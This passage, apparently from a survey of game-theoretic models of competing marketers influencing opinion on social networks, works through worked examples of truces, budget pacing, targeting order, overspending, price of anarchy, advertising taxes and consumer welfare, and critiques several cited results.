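Varma and colleagues show that both marketers earn more under the plan than under repeated competition. They don't show that the plan is an equilibrium, and a simple test shows that it isn't one without some further threat.

Suppose both marketers have agreed to stop advertising to the agent with an influence power of 3, whose opinion is 1/3. They earn 1 and 2 per campaign. If marketer 1 breaks the agreement while marketer 2 stays silent, its best response is to spend √2 − 1, or about 0.41. This raises the opinion to 0.53 and marketer 1's profit to 1.17, a gain of 0.17. If marketer 2 breaks the agreement instead, it also spends 0.41, which lowers the opinion to 0.24 and raises its profit by 0.09. These are only the gains from the first campaign. If marketer 2 never responded to marketer 1's advertising, marketer 1 would keep the support it gained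 and earn 0.59 more in every later campaign without spending again.

The obvious threat is to start advertising again after a betrayal. Its strength depends on how the marketers would compete afterwards. A marketer that looks ahead has a reason to spend more, so the marketers wouldn't simply return to the one-campaign equilibrium. As long as both advertise to an agent, each unit of opinion that marketer 1 already holds saves it λ1 in the next campaign.

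Varma and colleagues leave open which strategies form an equilibrium over many campaigns, but the case of one agent is simple enough to solve. Suppose each marketer values the next campaign's profit at 90% of this campaign's. Marketer 1 then acts as if the agent's influence power were 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9, and marketer 2 as if it were 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.45. The agent's opinion settles at 0.36, and the marketers spend 0.54 and 0.95 and earn 0.54 and 1.44. Looking ahead therefore leaves both with less than the 0.67 and 1.67 they earn in the one-campaign equilibrium. It also makes the threat of competition after a betrayal more effective, because that competition is more expensive.

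With this threat, marketer 1 keeps to the agreement if it values profit from the next campaign at least 40% as much as profit from this one. Marketer 2 has less to gain from a betrayal, so about 20% is enough. The same calculation applies if the marketers value future profit as much as present profit but are unsure whether there will be another campaign. Marketer 1 then keeps to the agreement if the chance of another campaign is at least 40%.

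The threat of punishment fails if the marketers know which campaign is the last. Neither can later punish a betrayal in that campaign, so both advertise. Because they know this in advance, staying silent in the campaign before it earns them nothing later, so they advertise in that one too. The same argument applies to every earlier campaign. The 50-agent example has exactly five campaigns, so marketers who reasoned this way would never begin the truce. Parties that compete in a single election with a fixed date are in a similar position, whereas two soft-drink firms have no obvious last campaign.

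The threat also works only if each marketer can notice a betrayal. Varma and colleagues assume both can see all past spending and opinions. In practice, a rival's targeted advertisements can be hard to see, although a jump from 0.33 to 0.53 in one campaign would show up in a poll.

A contract could replace the threat, even in the last campaign, if a third party could verify spending and impose a fine. In the example, a fine above 0.17 would deter marketer 1 from breaking the agreement in the last campaign. Earlier campaigns would need a larger fine if marketer 2 had to stay silent even after a betrayal, because marketer 1 would keep the support it had gained. It would be better for the contract to release marketer 2 once marketer 1 breaks it. Competing firms might not be allowed to sign such a contract, since competition law often forbids agreements to restrict rivalry. A legal limit on campaign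 spending would have a similar effect without requiring an agreement.

### Plans fixed in advance

Marketers sometimes book all their advertising before the first campaign. Such a plan is called open-loop because it doesn't respond to what happens later. It can't include a threat to retaliate, so it can't support a truce. If marketer 2 planned to stay silent whatever happened, marketer 1 would plan to advertise.

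Etesami's existence result for such plans covers the payoffs that Varma and colleagues use. The marketers can also calculate an equilibrium in advance by simulating the whole game repeatedly, each time adjusting their plans in the direction that would have raised their profit. The plans change less and less, and their average converges to an equilibrium.

For the one-agent example, the long-run open-loop equilibrium has a short formula. The opinion stays at η, and the sum 1 + a1 + a2 equals ρ/(λ1 + λ2) plus the value placed on the next campaign's profit, which gives 2 + 0.9 = 2.9. Compared with the other ways of competing, the results per campaign are:

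| | Marketer 1 spends | Marketer 2 spends | Opinion | Profit 1 | Profit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Each considers one campaign at a time | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Each looks ahead and reacts | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.44 |
| Each fixes its plan in advance | 0.63 | 1.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 1.37 |

Marketers spend the most when their plans are fixed, because part of any extra support they win lasts into later campaigns. Extra support is worth less to a marketer that expects its rival to react, since the rival will soon win it back.

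Etesami illustrates the simulation method with three agents in a line, two campaigns and total budgets of 3 and 5. The example tests the algorithm more than it tests competition. All agents start at 0.5, a unit of advertising costs 1, and an agent is worth one unit each time opinions are counted. The first small amount spent on advertising in the first campaign raises opinion by half that amount. The gain is counted twice, so it only just covers the cost, and further advertising loses money. Both budgets therefore go unspent in equilibrium. The paper leaves computing equilibria in which marketers react to each other to future work.

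### Spreading a budget over unknown audiences

Each campaign in Bastopcu and colleagues' game reaches new people, so only the marketers' total budgets link the campaigns, because money spent on today's audience isn't available for tomorrow's. Their uniqueness result assumes that the marketers know all the audiences in advance. In the harder case, the marketers see each audience only when it arrives.

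In the proposed method, the marketer sets an internal price for its own money. In each campaign, it calculates its best response as if advertising cost that price per unit. If it spends more than its average budget per campaign, it raises the price for the next one, and if it spends less, it lowers the price. For example, if the average budget is 1, the marketer spends 1.5, and the adjustment rate is 0.1, the price rises by about 5%. These adjustments tend to keep the marketer from running out of money early or having much left at the end.

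For a single marketer, Bastopcu and colleagues prove that the average loss from not knowing the future shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, where K is the number of campaigns, so quadrupling the number of campaigns halves this bound. In simulations with four agents and up to 100 campaigns, the average loss falls towards zero, but it falls more slowly for marketers with smaller budgets.

They extend the result to two marketers who both use the method. According to their theorem, neither could gain more than an amount of order 1/√K per campaign by changing its plan, and average profits approach those of the equilibrium with known audiences. One step of the proof is doubtful because the single-marketer result assumes that conditions in each campaign are independent random draws, which may not hold when a rival is also adjusting its spending.

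Each marketer also needs more information when it has more than one rival. It can work out a single rival's spending from the change in opinions, but with several rivals it can work out only their total spending, so it needs to know everyone's budget and initial price. Bastopcu and colleagues suggest that a central authority could publish all the internal prices before each campaign. An advertising platform might be able to do this, though competitors would have to trust it with their budgets.

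### Choosing when to target someone

If a marketer can reach only one person at a time, the order of its targets matters. In *Dynamic competition over social networks*, Mandel and Venel (2020) study two marketers who each target one agent per round. A targeted agent averages its neighbours' opinions with the position of the marketer who targeted it. Targeting is free, so marketers have no reason to stop, and each tries to move average opinion over the whole game towards its own side.

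The game has a well-defined long-run result if the network mixes opinions thoroughly, meaning that after enough rounds every agent's opinion depends on everyone's initial opinion. Marketer 1 can then keep the average opinion from falling noticeably below a certain value, and marketer 2 can keep it from rising noticeably above that same value. Neither needs to know how long the game will last, as long as it is long enough.

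This value doesn't depend on initial opinions, because the marketers' messages reduce the effect of those opinions by at least a fixed proportion every set number of rounds. Initial opinions also lose their effect in the game of Varma and colleagues when some agent is always above the threshold, but the agents there reach a consensus. In this game, they generally remain divided because the marketers keep targeting different people.

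A marketer can use its turn to undo what its rival just did or to spread its own message further, and the better choice depends on the network. Mandel and Venel first consider very symmetric networks, in which each agent gives some weight to one particular agent and divides the rest equally among everyone, and no two agents favour the same one. If the marketers are equally strong and can see each other's moves, the best strategy is purely defensive, with each targeting the agent who listens most to the rival's last target.

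Suppose several agents sit in a circle and each copies the neighbor on the left. Targeted agents give equal weight to that neighbor and the marketer. All opinions start at 0.5. Marketer 2 targets agent A, whose opinion falls to 0.25. In the next round, agent B would copy A and also fall to 0.25, but if marketer 1 targets B, B's opinion rises to 0.63. A marketer who always does this can guarantee at least half of total opinion on average. An equivalent rule is to target whoever currently disagrees with the marketer most.

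This strategy requires the marketers to see each other's moves. If they can't, and there are at least three agents and three rounds, these networks have no equilibrium without randomisation, unless every agent listens equally to everyone. A rival who could predict a fixed list of targets could counter each one in turn.

The defensive rule can also fail when the network is slightly different. In an example from Mandel and Venel, three agents each listen equally to themselves and one other agent, and a marketer that knows its rival will play defensively can get ahead within three rounds. In longer games this advantage fades, so the rule is still nearly optimal.

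In strongly hierarchical networks, a marketer's best strategy does not depend on what the rival does. In each round, the marketer targets the agent whose opinion will have the most influence during the remaining rounds. In a star-shaped network, this is always the agent at the centre. In some tree-shaped networks with one dominant branch, the best target changes over time. The marketer starts near the top of the tree, while opinions still have time to travel down, and moves towards the bottom as the end approaches. This is similar to the earlier choice between the celebrity and the adviser, except that the marketer can now target the adviser first and the celebrity later.

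These plans are equilibria even if neither marketer can see the other's moves, because the same agent remains the best target whatever the rival does.

If the marketers are equally weak and all agents are equally open to their messages, timing hardly matters in a very long game. If one agent has more long-run weight than any other, each marketer can target that agent in every round.

Mandel and Venel also searched by computer for sequences of targets that would do better than an equally strong rival with any single fixed target. They used random networks of 10, 25 and 50 agents with different densities, 20 networks of each kind:

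| Length of game | Networks in which the search succeeded |
|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 91 of 180 |
| 25 rounds | 52 of 180 |
| 50 rounds | 36 of 180 |

The search rarely succeeded in large networks and long games. Changing targets may be less useful there, perhaps because some agents become central enough to be the best target throughout. But the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with network size and game length, so the search may have missed good ones. The figures therefore give a minimum for how often changing targets helps.

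### Influencers who moderate their message

Marketers can also vary what they say over time. In all the models so far, a marketer always argues for its own position and reaches the people it chooses. *Competition of Influencers* (Galante, Garetto and Leonardi, 2024) models social media influencers on a platform that shows their posts only to users with fairly similar opinions. Users who don't see a post drift back towards their original opinion. An influencer with an extreme position may therefore need to express a more moderate one at first.

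With a single influencer and two groups of users, the best approach is to bring the groups together and then move both towards the influencer's position. In one simulation, the groups start at opposite ends of the opinion scale and drift back there when they see no posts. An influencer who maximises the effect of each post keeps the loyal group but never reaches the other one. The optimal strategy temporarily loses some support in the loyal group, but it reaches the distant group and ends with a higher average. The difference between the two strategies almost disappears if posts reach users more than half the scale away.

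In the competitive version, one influencer wants users' opinions at 0 and the other wants them at 1. Each decides in advance how many moderate posts to make before it switches to its real position. When the situation is symmetric, both make a larger number of moderate posts when users are harder to influence. When users start closer to one influencer's position, the other influencer generally stays moderate for longer. Some settings have no equilibrium without randomisation.

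Galante and colleagues then let popularity change. Favourable reactions to a post make the influencer more popular, and an influencer with a larger share of total popularity reaches users with more distant opinions. In a simulation with ten posts and an audience that leans towards 0, the audience splits into two camps if popularity responds slowly, but if it responds quickly, the influencer at 0 reaches more and more people and attracts nearly all of them.

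An initial advantage therefore has very different consequences here than under the jump rule. In the game of Varma and colleagues, the favoured marketer's lead disappears when some agent is always above the threshold. When popularity determines reach, a lead makes the next post more effective and can grow. The second result comes from simulations of particular settings and has not been proved in general. It also depends on the platform showing popular accounts to more people, a policy the platform could change.

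### When adjustment fails to settle

An equilibrium is a good prediction only if marketers can find it. In Gentil and Bhaya's model, marketers push opinions up or down in every round. Opinions in the three-agent network settle if the marketers calculate each round's equilibrium exactly, but they may instead respond to what their rivals did in the last round.

First suppose opinions stay fixed while the marketers adjust. If they take turns, they always reach the equilibrium. If they all adjust at once, two marketers always reach it, but three or more may not.

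Gentil and Bhaya give an example with three identical marketers, each of whom reaches all three agents at full strength and faces a penalty γ for pushing. If all three push too hard by the same amount, each responds to the excess from the other two by pushing less, and together they cut back too much. The excess becomes a shortfall 6/(3 + γ) times as large, so the error shrinks with each repetition only if γ is above 3.

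Opinions also move between adjustments, so each marketer responds both to the others' last pushes and to the effect those pushes have already had. This makes the overreaction worse, and opinions settle only if the penalty γ is above 7.5. At γ = 6, the marketers would reach the equilibrium if opinions stayed fixed, but they don't when opinions move.

Conflict isn't necessary for this to happen. Suppose γ is 6, all three marketers want every opinion at 0.5, and all opinions start at 0.6. If nobody was pushing before, the opinions in successive rounds are:

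0.60, 0.50, 0.57, 0.46, 0.57, 0.42, 0.60, 0.38, …

The first pushes happen to bring opinions exactly to 0.5. Each marketer then expects the other two to keep pushing down, so all three push up. The swings eventually grow by about 22% per round. If the marketers took turns, opinions in this network would settle at 0.5 for any positive penalty.

Freezing opinions can also prevent convergence. In another example from Gentil and Bhaya, three marketers reach only one of two agents, and the network dampens the effect of their advertising. Simultaneous adjustment diverges when opinions are frozen but settles when opinions move. A test with frozen opinions can therefore wrongly predict either convergence or divergence.

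Large penalties prevent the overreaction but also make marketers slow to correct opinions. In the three-agent network with two marketers who calculate the equilibrium exactly, the gap between current and final opinions eventually shrinks by 70% per round when the penalty is 1, by about 2% when it is 100, and by about 0.2% when it is 1,000. At the slowest of these rates, halving the gap takes roughly 300 rounds.

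Even a single marketer can destabilise a network if it plans only one round ahead. In Gentil and Bhaya's example, agents 1 and 2 copy agent 3, who gives a weight of 0.9 to agent 1 and 0.1 to agent 2. Without advertising, opinions can alternate forever between the two sides. The marketer's advertising affects agent 2 with strength 10 and agent 3 with strength 5. The marketer mainly corrects agent 2, on whom its advertising has the most immediate effect, but this also pushes agent 3 the wrong way. Agent 3 has ten times as much influence on the alternation as agent 2, so the swings grow whatever the penalty.

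## What competition costs and who pays

When a marketer decides how much to spend on advertising, it counts the support it will gain but ignores the support its rivals will lose. Competing marketers therefore tend to spend more than is best for them as a group. How much they lose by this depends on whether advertising wins them anything besides each other's customers.

### Overspending on a hub

In the model of Bimpikis and colleagues, firms can choose how much to spend and how to divide it. Each unit of advertising costs the same, and the contest success function is h = x/(x + y + 1), where x and y are the two firms' spending on an agent.

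Suppose a unit of advertising costs 1 and one hub is worth 4, meaning that a firm would earn 4 if every marketer message to the hub favoured it. The firms' profits from the hub are then

4x/(x + y + 1) − x and 4y/(x + y + 1) − y.

The firms' joint profit depends only on their total spending, S, and equals 4S/(S + 1) − S. Its derivative, 4/(S + 1)² − 1, is zero at S = 1, where joint profit is highest. At that point, revenue is 2, spending is 1 and profit is 1.

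Another unit of spending adds 4(y + 1)/(x + y + 1)² − 1 to a firm's own profit. If each firm considers only that profit and both spend the same amount, they stop at x = √3/2, or about 0.87, where this gain is zero. Together they spend 1.73 and keep only 0.80 as profit. The additional 0.73 of spending raises their combined share of the marketers' messages from 50% to 63%, at the expense of the status quo, but brings in only 0.54 of extra revenue.

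The loss grows with the value of the hub:

| Value of hub ÷ unit cost | Best total spending | Equilibrium spending | Best joint profit | Equilibrium profit | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 9 | 2.00 | 4.34 | 4.00 | 2.97 | 26% |
| 16 | 3.00 | 7.90 | 9.00 | 6.30 | 30% |
| 100 | 9.00 | 49.98 | 81.00 | 48.06 | 41% |

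Initial advertising mostly takes messages from the status quo, which benefits the firms jointly. Once the firms have most of the messages, further advertising mainly moves messages from one firm to the other. The total spending that maximizes joint profit therefore grows with the square root of the hub's value, while equilibrium spending approaches half of that value. As the hub's value grows, the share of possible joint profit that the firms lose approaches half, as in the earlier single-agent contest with no status quo.

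Competition costs the rivals more profit when the network is unequal. They lose 2.05 with two hubs worth 9 each, but 2.72 with one hub worth 16 and another worth 2, although the total value is the same. They still earn more in the unequal network, 6.45 instead of 5.95, because the profit they could have earned together is also higher there.

A single firm and competing firms both advertise to every agent worth more than the unit cost and to no one else, but competing firms spend too much on each agent.

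### The claim that a concave contest removes the waste

A social media platform decides how advertisers' spending translates into messages, so it could in principle choose a contest rule that discourages overspending. Mandal, Agrawal and Nath (2025), in *Likes, Budgets, and Equilibria*, claim to have found a whole family of such rules. They extend the model of Bimpikis and colleagues to any number of firms with equal budgets, and consider rules of the form

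f(own spending)/(sum of f over all firms + δ),

where f is concave and increasing, f(0) = 0 and δ is positive. According to their theorem, the game then has a single equilibrium, in which all firms choose the same plan and their welfare is as high as possible. They measure welfare by several kinds of average of the firms' profits, including the ordinary mean and the lowest profit.

The hub example contradicts this. Its contest rule belongs to the family, with f(x) = x and δ = 1, and Mandal and colleagues use f(x) = x as a concave rule in their simulations. In one suitable network, ten followers listen only to a hub, the hub listens equally to all ten, and half of all messages come from neighbours. Their payoff formula gives the hub a value of 4 and each follower a value of 0.7. With a unit cost of 1, each firm spends nothing on the followers and 0.87 on the hub, within the model's budget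 of 1, and earns 0.40. If each spent 0.5 on the hub instead, each would earn 0.50.

The proof goes wrong where it compares the planner's problem with a firm's. The planner raises all firms' spending together, whereas a firm raises only its own. The proof treats the marginal gain as equal in both cases, which leaves out the rival's loss. When both firms spend 0.5 on the hub, a small joint increase gains them nothing. If one firm increases its spending alone, it gains 0.5 per unit and its rival loses 0.5. The firm therefore keeps spending past the point where the planner would stop. The same objection applies to any rule under which one firm's advertising reduces another's chance of success, unless something else prevents overspending.

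Mandal and colleagues recognise that competition can be wasteful under other rules. In their example, two firms compete for five agents under the rule e^x/(e^x + e^y + 0.5), which gives each firm 40% of the messages even if neither spends anything. Each firm would earn 2.0 without advertising, compared with about 1.04 and 1.10 at the reported equilibrium, where each spends its whole budget of 1.

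Those plans are not an equilibrium. Under this rule, a unit of spending raises a firm's chance of success by at most 0.25, and no agent in the example is worth more than about 1.2, so each unit spent returns at most about 0.3. If only the first firm stopped advertising, its profit would rise from 1.04 to about 1.82. Each firm does best by spending nothing, whatever the other does, so competition leads to the best outcome in this example.

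The simulations support the theorem, but under conditions that make overspending difficult. Three firms compete for 100 simulated customers. For each rule, they start from 50 different divisions of their budgets. Average welfare approaches the best possible level under the two concave rules. It stays at about 94% of that level under the exponential rule and is lower still when f(x) = x².

Each firm has a budget of only 1, or 0.01 per customer. If the firms spread their budgets evenly and δ = 1, then under the rule with f(x) = x, a little extra advertising by one firm harms its two rivals by a combined total of only about 2% of what that firm gains. Because the firms hardly harm each other at this budget, a result close to the optimum is little evidence of what they would do with larger budgets.

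### A loss without overspending

Gentil and Bhaya measure the marketers' loss by the price of competition, their total cost at equilibrium divided by the lowest total they could reach by coordinating. In their example, marketer 1 wants agents 1, 2 and 3 to hold opinions of 1, 0 and 0, and marketer 2 wants them to hold opinions of 0, 0 and 1. Once opinions stop changing, the marketers' combined cost per round is 1.576. Starting the round from the same opinions, they could have reduced it to 1.349 by coordinating, so competition raises the cost by 16.8%.

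The marketers push too little. Marketer 1 pushes opinions up with a strength of 0.04, and marketer 2 pushes them down with a strength of 0.03. The agents' opinions stay at 0.60, 0.53 and 0.49. Both marketers want agent 2 at 0, but neither moves that agent far from the middle. Marketer 1 can't push agent 2 down without also pushing down agent 1, whom it wants at 1.

If the marketers minimised their joint cost, both would push opinions down, with strengths of 0.11 and 0.16, and the opinions would fall to 0.42, 0.34 and 0.32. The marketers would spend more effort than when they compete, but the opinions would be closer to their goals on average. In the earlier disputes over a single agent, the best joint plan was not to push at all, so competition there did produce too much effort.

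The 16.8% figure also depends on how much conflict the marketers can't avoid. Since they disagree about agents 1 and 3, no set of opinions could bring their combined cost below 1. Competition raises the cost above this minimum from 0.35 to 0.58, an increase of about 65%. Gentil and Bhaya point out that their ratio describes one game in one state. It doesn't show how bad competition could be in another network.

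### Bounds for seeding contests

For a whole class of games, the price of anarchy compares the best attainable welfare with the welfare of the worst equilibrium. Goyal and Kearns (2011), in *Competitive Contagion in Networks*, calculate it for firms that give their product to a fixed number of seeds and hope that it spreads. They measure welfare as the total number of people who adopt either product. The firms can't overspend because the number of seeds is fixed, but they can reduce welfare by choosing the wrong people.

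A person who hasn't adopted either product decides in two steps. The switching function f gives the chance that they adopt one at all, based on the fraction of their neighbours who already have either product. The selection function g then gives the chance that they choose a particular firm's product, based on that firm's share of those neighbours. Once people adopt a product, they keep it.

If f is concave and g is linear, the price of anarchy is at most 4 in every network, meaning that the best possible total number of adopters is at most four times the total at any equilibrium. This bound holds because a firm never loses adopters when its rival leaves, and the total number of adopters never falls when a rival arrives.

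- One firm, say Red, has at least half of T* in the best plan. If Red switched to its seeds from that plan while Blue kept its equilibrium seeds, there would be at least T*/2 adopters in total.
- Blue would have at most T of them, because even without Red its seeds would win no more than T.
- Red would therefore have at least T*/2 − T. At equilibrium Red can't gain by switching, so it must already have at least that many adopters, and it can't have more than T.

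It follows that T is at least T*/2 − T, so T* is at most 4T.

This guarantee disappears if f is even slightly convex. Suppose f(x) = x² and people are arranged in layers, with each layer influencing the next. If half of one layer adopts, a quarter of the next layer does, then 6%, then less than 1%. If everyone in the first layer adopts, so does everyone below. A firm may therefore need its rival's seeds nearby to get its own product adopted. Both firms can get stuck in a small part of the network because neither benefits from moving alone, even though both would do much better if they moved together to a larger part. Goyal and Kearns construct networks where this loss is arbitrarily large. They also report a result by Hoda Heidari that even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad in such cases.

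Goyal and Kearns also ask whether networks favour richer firms. Their budget multiplier divides the ratio of the firms' adopters by the ratio of their budgets, at the equilibrium where the result is largest. If f is concave and g is linear, the multiplier is at most 2 in equilibria without randomisation, so a firm with twice as many seeds as its rival can win up to four times as many adopters.

A selection function that favours the more popular product also removes this limit. If people choose in proportion to the squares of the firms' shares, a firm with 60% of the adopters in one layer gets about 69% in the next, then 84%, then 96%. With a linear selection function, its share would stay at 60%.

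These bounds depend on fixed budgets. In *New Models for Competitive Contagion*, Draief, Heidari and Kearns let firms buy as many seeds as they want, and find that both the price of anarchy and the budget multiplier can then be unlimited for almost any f and g. In one of their networks, a person at the top influences a middle layer, which influences a bottom layer. Suppose the middle layer has 10 people and the bottom layer has 11, a seed costs 0.5, and each new adopter who isn't a seed is worth 1.

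The best joint plan is to give the product to the person at the top, which wins 21 new adopters at a cost of 0.5, for a profit of 20.5. But in one equilibrium, both firms seed all ten people in the middle. Their 20 seeds cost 10 and win the 11 people at the bottom, for a joint profit of 1. Neither firm can do better by changing its plan alone, because seeding the person at the top is useless once everyone in the middle has a product. With 100 people in the middle and 101 at the bottom, the best joint profit would be 200.5, and the equilibrium profit would still be 1.

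Draief and colleagues also consider products such as messaging apps, which are worth more when their users know one another. A firm's payoff then includes the number of links between its adopters. With fixed budgets, a concave f and a linear g, the budget multiplier is at most 8(k + 1), where k is the larger number of seeds. The bound has to grow with the budget, because a firm with ten times as many users in a close-knit group has about 100 times as many links between them.

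### Whether targeting helps the rivals

Bimpikis and colleagues show that, in their model, being able to target influential people doesn't hurt rival firms when they choose their own budgets under the contest rule from the hub example. At equilibrium, both firms earn at least as much with targeted advertising as with mass advertising, in which each firm spreads its spending evenly across agents.

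For example, suppose one agent is worth 7 and another is worth 1, with a unit cost of 1. With mass advertising, the firms treat each agent as worth the average, 4. Each firm spends 0.87 on each agent and earns 0.80 in total. With targeting, each firm spends 1.66 on the valuable agent and nothing on the other, and earns 1.03. Targeting intensifies competition for the valuable agent, but the firms save the money they were spending on an agent who wasn't worth advertising to.

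Zubcsek and Sarvary (2009) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Direct Marketing on a Social Network*. In their model, firms pay to send messages to individual consumers, who pass them on to their neighbours. A firm earns an average of 1 from a consumer who has heard only of its product, and p from one who has heard of both. When p is small, competition drives prices down so far that two firms together earn much less from a consumer than one would alone.

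In the paper's example, 100 consumers form ten groups of ten whose members all know each other, a message costs 0.7, and p = 0.05. If the two firms can't target their messages, one sends 15 at random and earns 13.89, while the other sends 12 and earns 7.99. If they can target, one message is enough to inform a whole group. A group is worth 10 to a firm that reaches it alone, but only 0.5 to each firm if both reach it, which is less than the cost of a message, so at equilibrium each group hears from exactly one firm. In the most unequal equilibrium, one firm takes all ten groups and earns 93, while the other earns nothing.

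Only one firm loses in this example, and only if it gets no groups. A single group would earn it 9.3, more than 7.99. Targeting leads the firms to different consumers here, while random messages cause the overlap, with about 61% of consumers hearing of both products. Zubcsek and Sarvary instead attribute the danger to firms' incentive to target the same consumers.

Their explanation does fit a slightly higher value of p. At p = 0.08, a group that both firms reach is worth 0.8 to each, more than the cost of a message, so both firms target every group at equilibrium and each earns only 1. Without targeting, each would send 14 messages and earn about 11.5. Targeting hurts both firms here because random messages would have left each with some consumers who hadn't heard of its rival.

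The two models therefore give different results for two reasons. Mass advertising in the model of Bimpikis and colleagues reaches everyone, so it can't lead the firms to reach different people by chance, as random messages do. Their model also has no prices. When a second firm advertises to an agent, the firms' combined share of messages rises, whereas in the direct-marketing model their combined revenue from a consumer collapses. Targeting is most likely to harm rivals if their products are close substitutes and customers use one firm's offer to bargain with the other.

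### Waste at rest, and a tax to stop it

Under the jump rule, marketers keep paying for advertising after opinions have settled, and from their point of view all of that spending is wasted. If both have the same unit cost λ, opinions settle at 1/2, and each marketer buys ρ/(4λ) − 1/2 units for every agent it still targets. Multiplying by λ and adding the two bills gives the waste per targeted agent in each campaign:

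ρ/2 − λ.

When a unit of advertising costs 1, the marketers together spend 0.5 on an agent with an influence power of 3. When a unit costs 0.1, they spend 1.4, so cheaper advertising raises their total spending. As the unit cost approaches zero, their spending approaches half of the revenue the agent brings in. At a unit cost of 1.5 or more, they spend nothing.

As in a single campaign, the network doesn't affect total spending if the marketers target everyone. When advertising is more expensive, unequal influence increases waste. At a unit cost of 0.4, the marketers ignore agent 1 in the three-agent network and waste 0.34 per campaign, compared with 0.30 if all three agents had the same influence.

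The plan to compete for a while and then stop would save this money, but it requires each marketer to trust or punish the other. A tax doesn't. If both marketers pay a tax t on every unit, their unit costs become λ1 + t and λ2 + t, and spending on an agent eventually ends once

λ1 + λ2 + 2t ≥ ρ.

With equal costs of 0.5 and an influence power of 3, a tax of 1 is enough to stop both marketers from spending on this agent. A smaller tax also helps. A tax of 0.5 reduces their combined spending per campaign from 1 to 0.5, half of which is tax. Each marketer's profit rises from 1 to 1.25, even if the government keeps the revenue.

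When the marketers' costs differ, the tax also changes where opinion settles. If the costs are 1 and 0.5, opinion rests at 1/3 without a tax. A tax of 0.75 makes the costs more similar, so marketer 1 advertises until opinion reaches 0.42, and then the spending ends. Most of the benefit goes to marketer 1, the less efficient one, whose profit rises from 0.67 to 1.25, while marketer 2's rises from 1.67 to 1.75. To end spending on every agent, the tax must be high enough to stop spending on the most influential one, and a tax that high would make it harder for a new marketer to challenge an established lead anywhere in the network.

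Firms might still oppose such a tax. In the hub example, a tax of 0.5 per unit would reduce their spending to the best joint level of 1. But unless the government returned the money, they would keep only 0.50 after paying the tax, compared with 0.80 without it. Advertising to the hub wins messages from the status quo, so the tax also falls on spending that benefits the firms.

### Counting the agents

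All these calculations count only the marketers' profits and leave out the agents, so a plan that maximises those profits could be good or bad for everyone else. Goyal and Kearns note that if people benefit from the products they adopt, a high price of anarchy means a loss to consumers too. By the same reasoning, advertising spending that is excessive when judged by profits alone can be worthwhile once consumers' benefits are counted.

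In the hub example, suppose hearing about the brands also benefits consumers. The rivals' total advertising of 1.73 is too much if this benefit is small, but too little if consumers gain more than about 87 cents for every dollar of revenue the firms earn from awareness. If the status quo is instead an established brand that serves people equally well, advertising only moves customers between firms, and the best amount is zero.

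Economists have studied this balance in more detail for informative advertising, which truthfully tells people what a product is and what it costs. An advertisement can create demand by reaching someone who knew of no product, but the firm usually captures only part of that person's benefit, so this effect leads to too little advertising. An advertisement can also offer someone a better match than the products they already knew. The firm then gains a whole sale even if the match is only slightly better, while a rival loses one. This business stealing can lead to too much advertising.

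Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro concluded in 1984 that, for a given number of firms, there is too much advertising. To reach this result, they assumed that every consumer sees at least one advertisement, so additional advertising could not create demand. Creane and Manduchi (2019), in *Informative Advertising in Monopolistically Competitive Markets*, drop this assumption and treat firms as a continuum, so that each is negligible. In the equilibria they study, firms always advertise too little.

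Their model places consumers' tastes and firms' products around a circle. A product is worth less to a consumer the further it is from their taste. The difference between an additional advertisement's value to society and its value to the firm equals the chance that the recipient has seen no other advertisement, multiplied by what the least suited consumer would gain from buying at the going price. Among people who have seen other advertisements, consumers' gain from better matches exactly offsets rival firms' loss of business.

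For instance, suppose a perfect match is worth 1.1, the worst match is worth 0.6, and people see two advertisements on average. The equilibrium price is 0.25, and 14% of people see no advertisement. One more advertisement is worth about 0.11 to the firm and 0.16 to society. This gap shrinks as more people see advertisements, but the value to the firm never exceeds the value to society.

Creane and Manduchi also find that a higher marginal cost of advertising can increase firms' profits, because it makes all of them advertise less. A tax has the same effect under the jump rule, but in Creane and Manduchi's model the reduction would harm society, because there is already too little advertising. Higher profits for marketers are therefore not enough to justify a tax. It also matters whether people learn from the advertisements. In the resting state of the jump rule they apparently don't, because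 each campaign leaves their opinions exactly where they were.

Prices can also set the interests of firms and consumers against each other. In the model of Zubcsek and Sarvary, a consumer who hears from one firm keeps an average surplus of 1, and one who hears from both keeps 2. Adding this up for the ten groups gives:

| | Firms' joint profit | Consumers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05, random messages | 22 | 156 | 178 |
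| p = 0.05, targeting | 93 | 100 | 193 |
| p = 0.08, random messages | 23 | 159 | 182 |
| p = 0.08, targeting | 2 | 200 | 202 |

Targeting raises the total in both cases because firms need fewer messages to inform everyone. At p = 0.05, it lets the firms divide the market, and consumers pay higher prices as a result. At p = 0.08, targeting hurts both firms, but consumers gain about twice as much as the firms lose.

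Political opinions usually have no price or purchase to measure, so researchers often measure disagreement instead. By this measure, the effect of competition depends on the model. Under the jump rule, two marketers who each advertise to everyone bring all agents to the same opinion at once, but marketers with permanent links can divide agents who would have reached a consensus on their own.

Less disagreement isn't always better for the people involved. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026), which studies which users' posts a platform should show to whom, divides users' losses into three parts: the average distance between what users do and what would be ideal for them, the noise around that average, and a loss from polarisation. Showing everyone's posts to everyone doesn't always minimise the total loss. In one example, hiding one user's posts raises welfare, but this gain disappears when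 welfare is calculated before users' types are known.

Agents can also agree on something false. Suppose the accurate opinion in the three-agent network is 0.7, and agents 1, 2 and 3 start at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If unit costs are 0.2 for marketer 1 and 0.1 for marketer 2, and conversations are long, both marketers advertise to all three agents and every opinion jumps to 1/3. Disagreement falls to zero, but the average error rises from 0.07 to 0.37. The final opinion depends on the marketers' relative costs, not on which opinion is accurate.

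Competition can also make messages less accurate. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Battling Influencers Game*, prove that in every equilibrium without randomisation, all influencers except at most one exaggerate as much as they can. Each expects the others to cancel part of its influence, so a moderate message would not move the audience as far as the influencer wants. *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (2025) proposes the Price of Misreporting, a measure of this kind of harm that bounds the social inefficiency when several adversaries compete.

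## Models of manipulation: marketers who spread falsehoods

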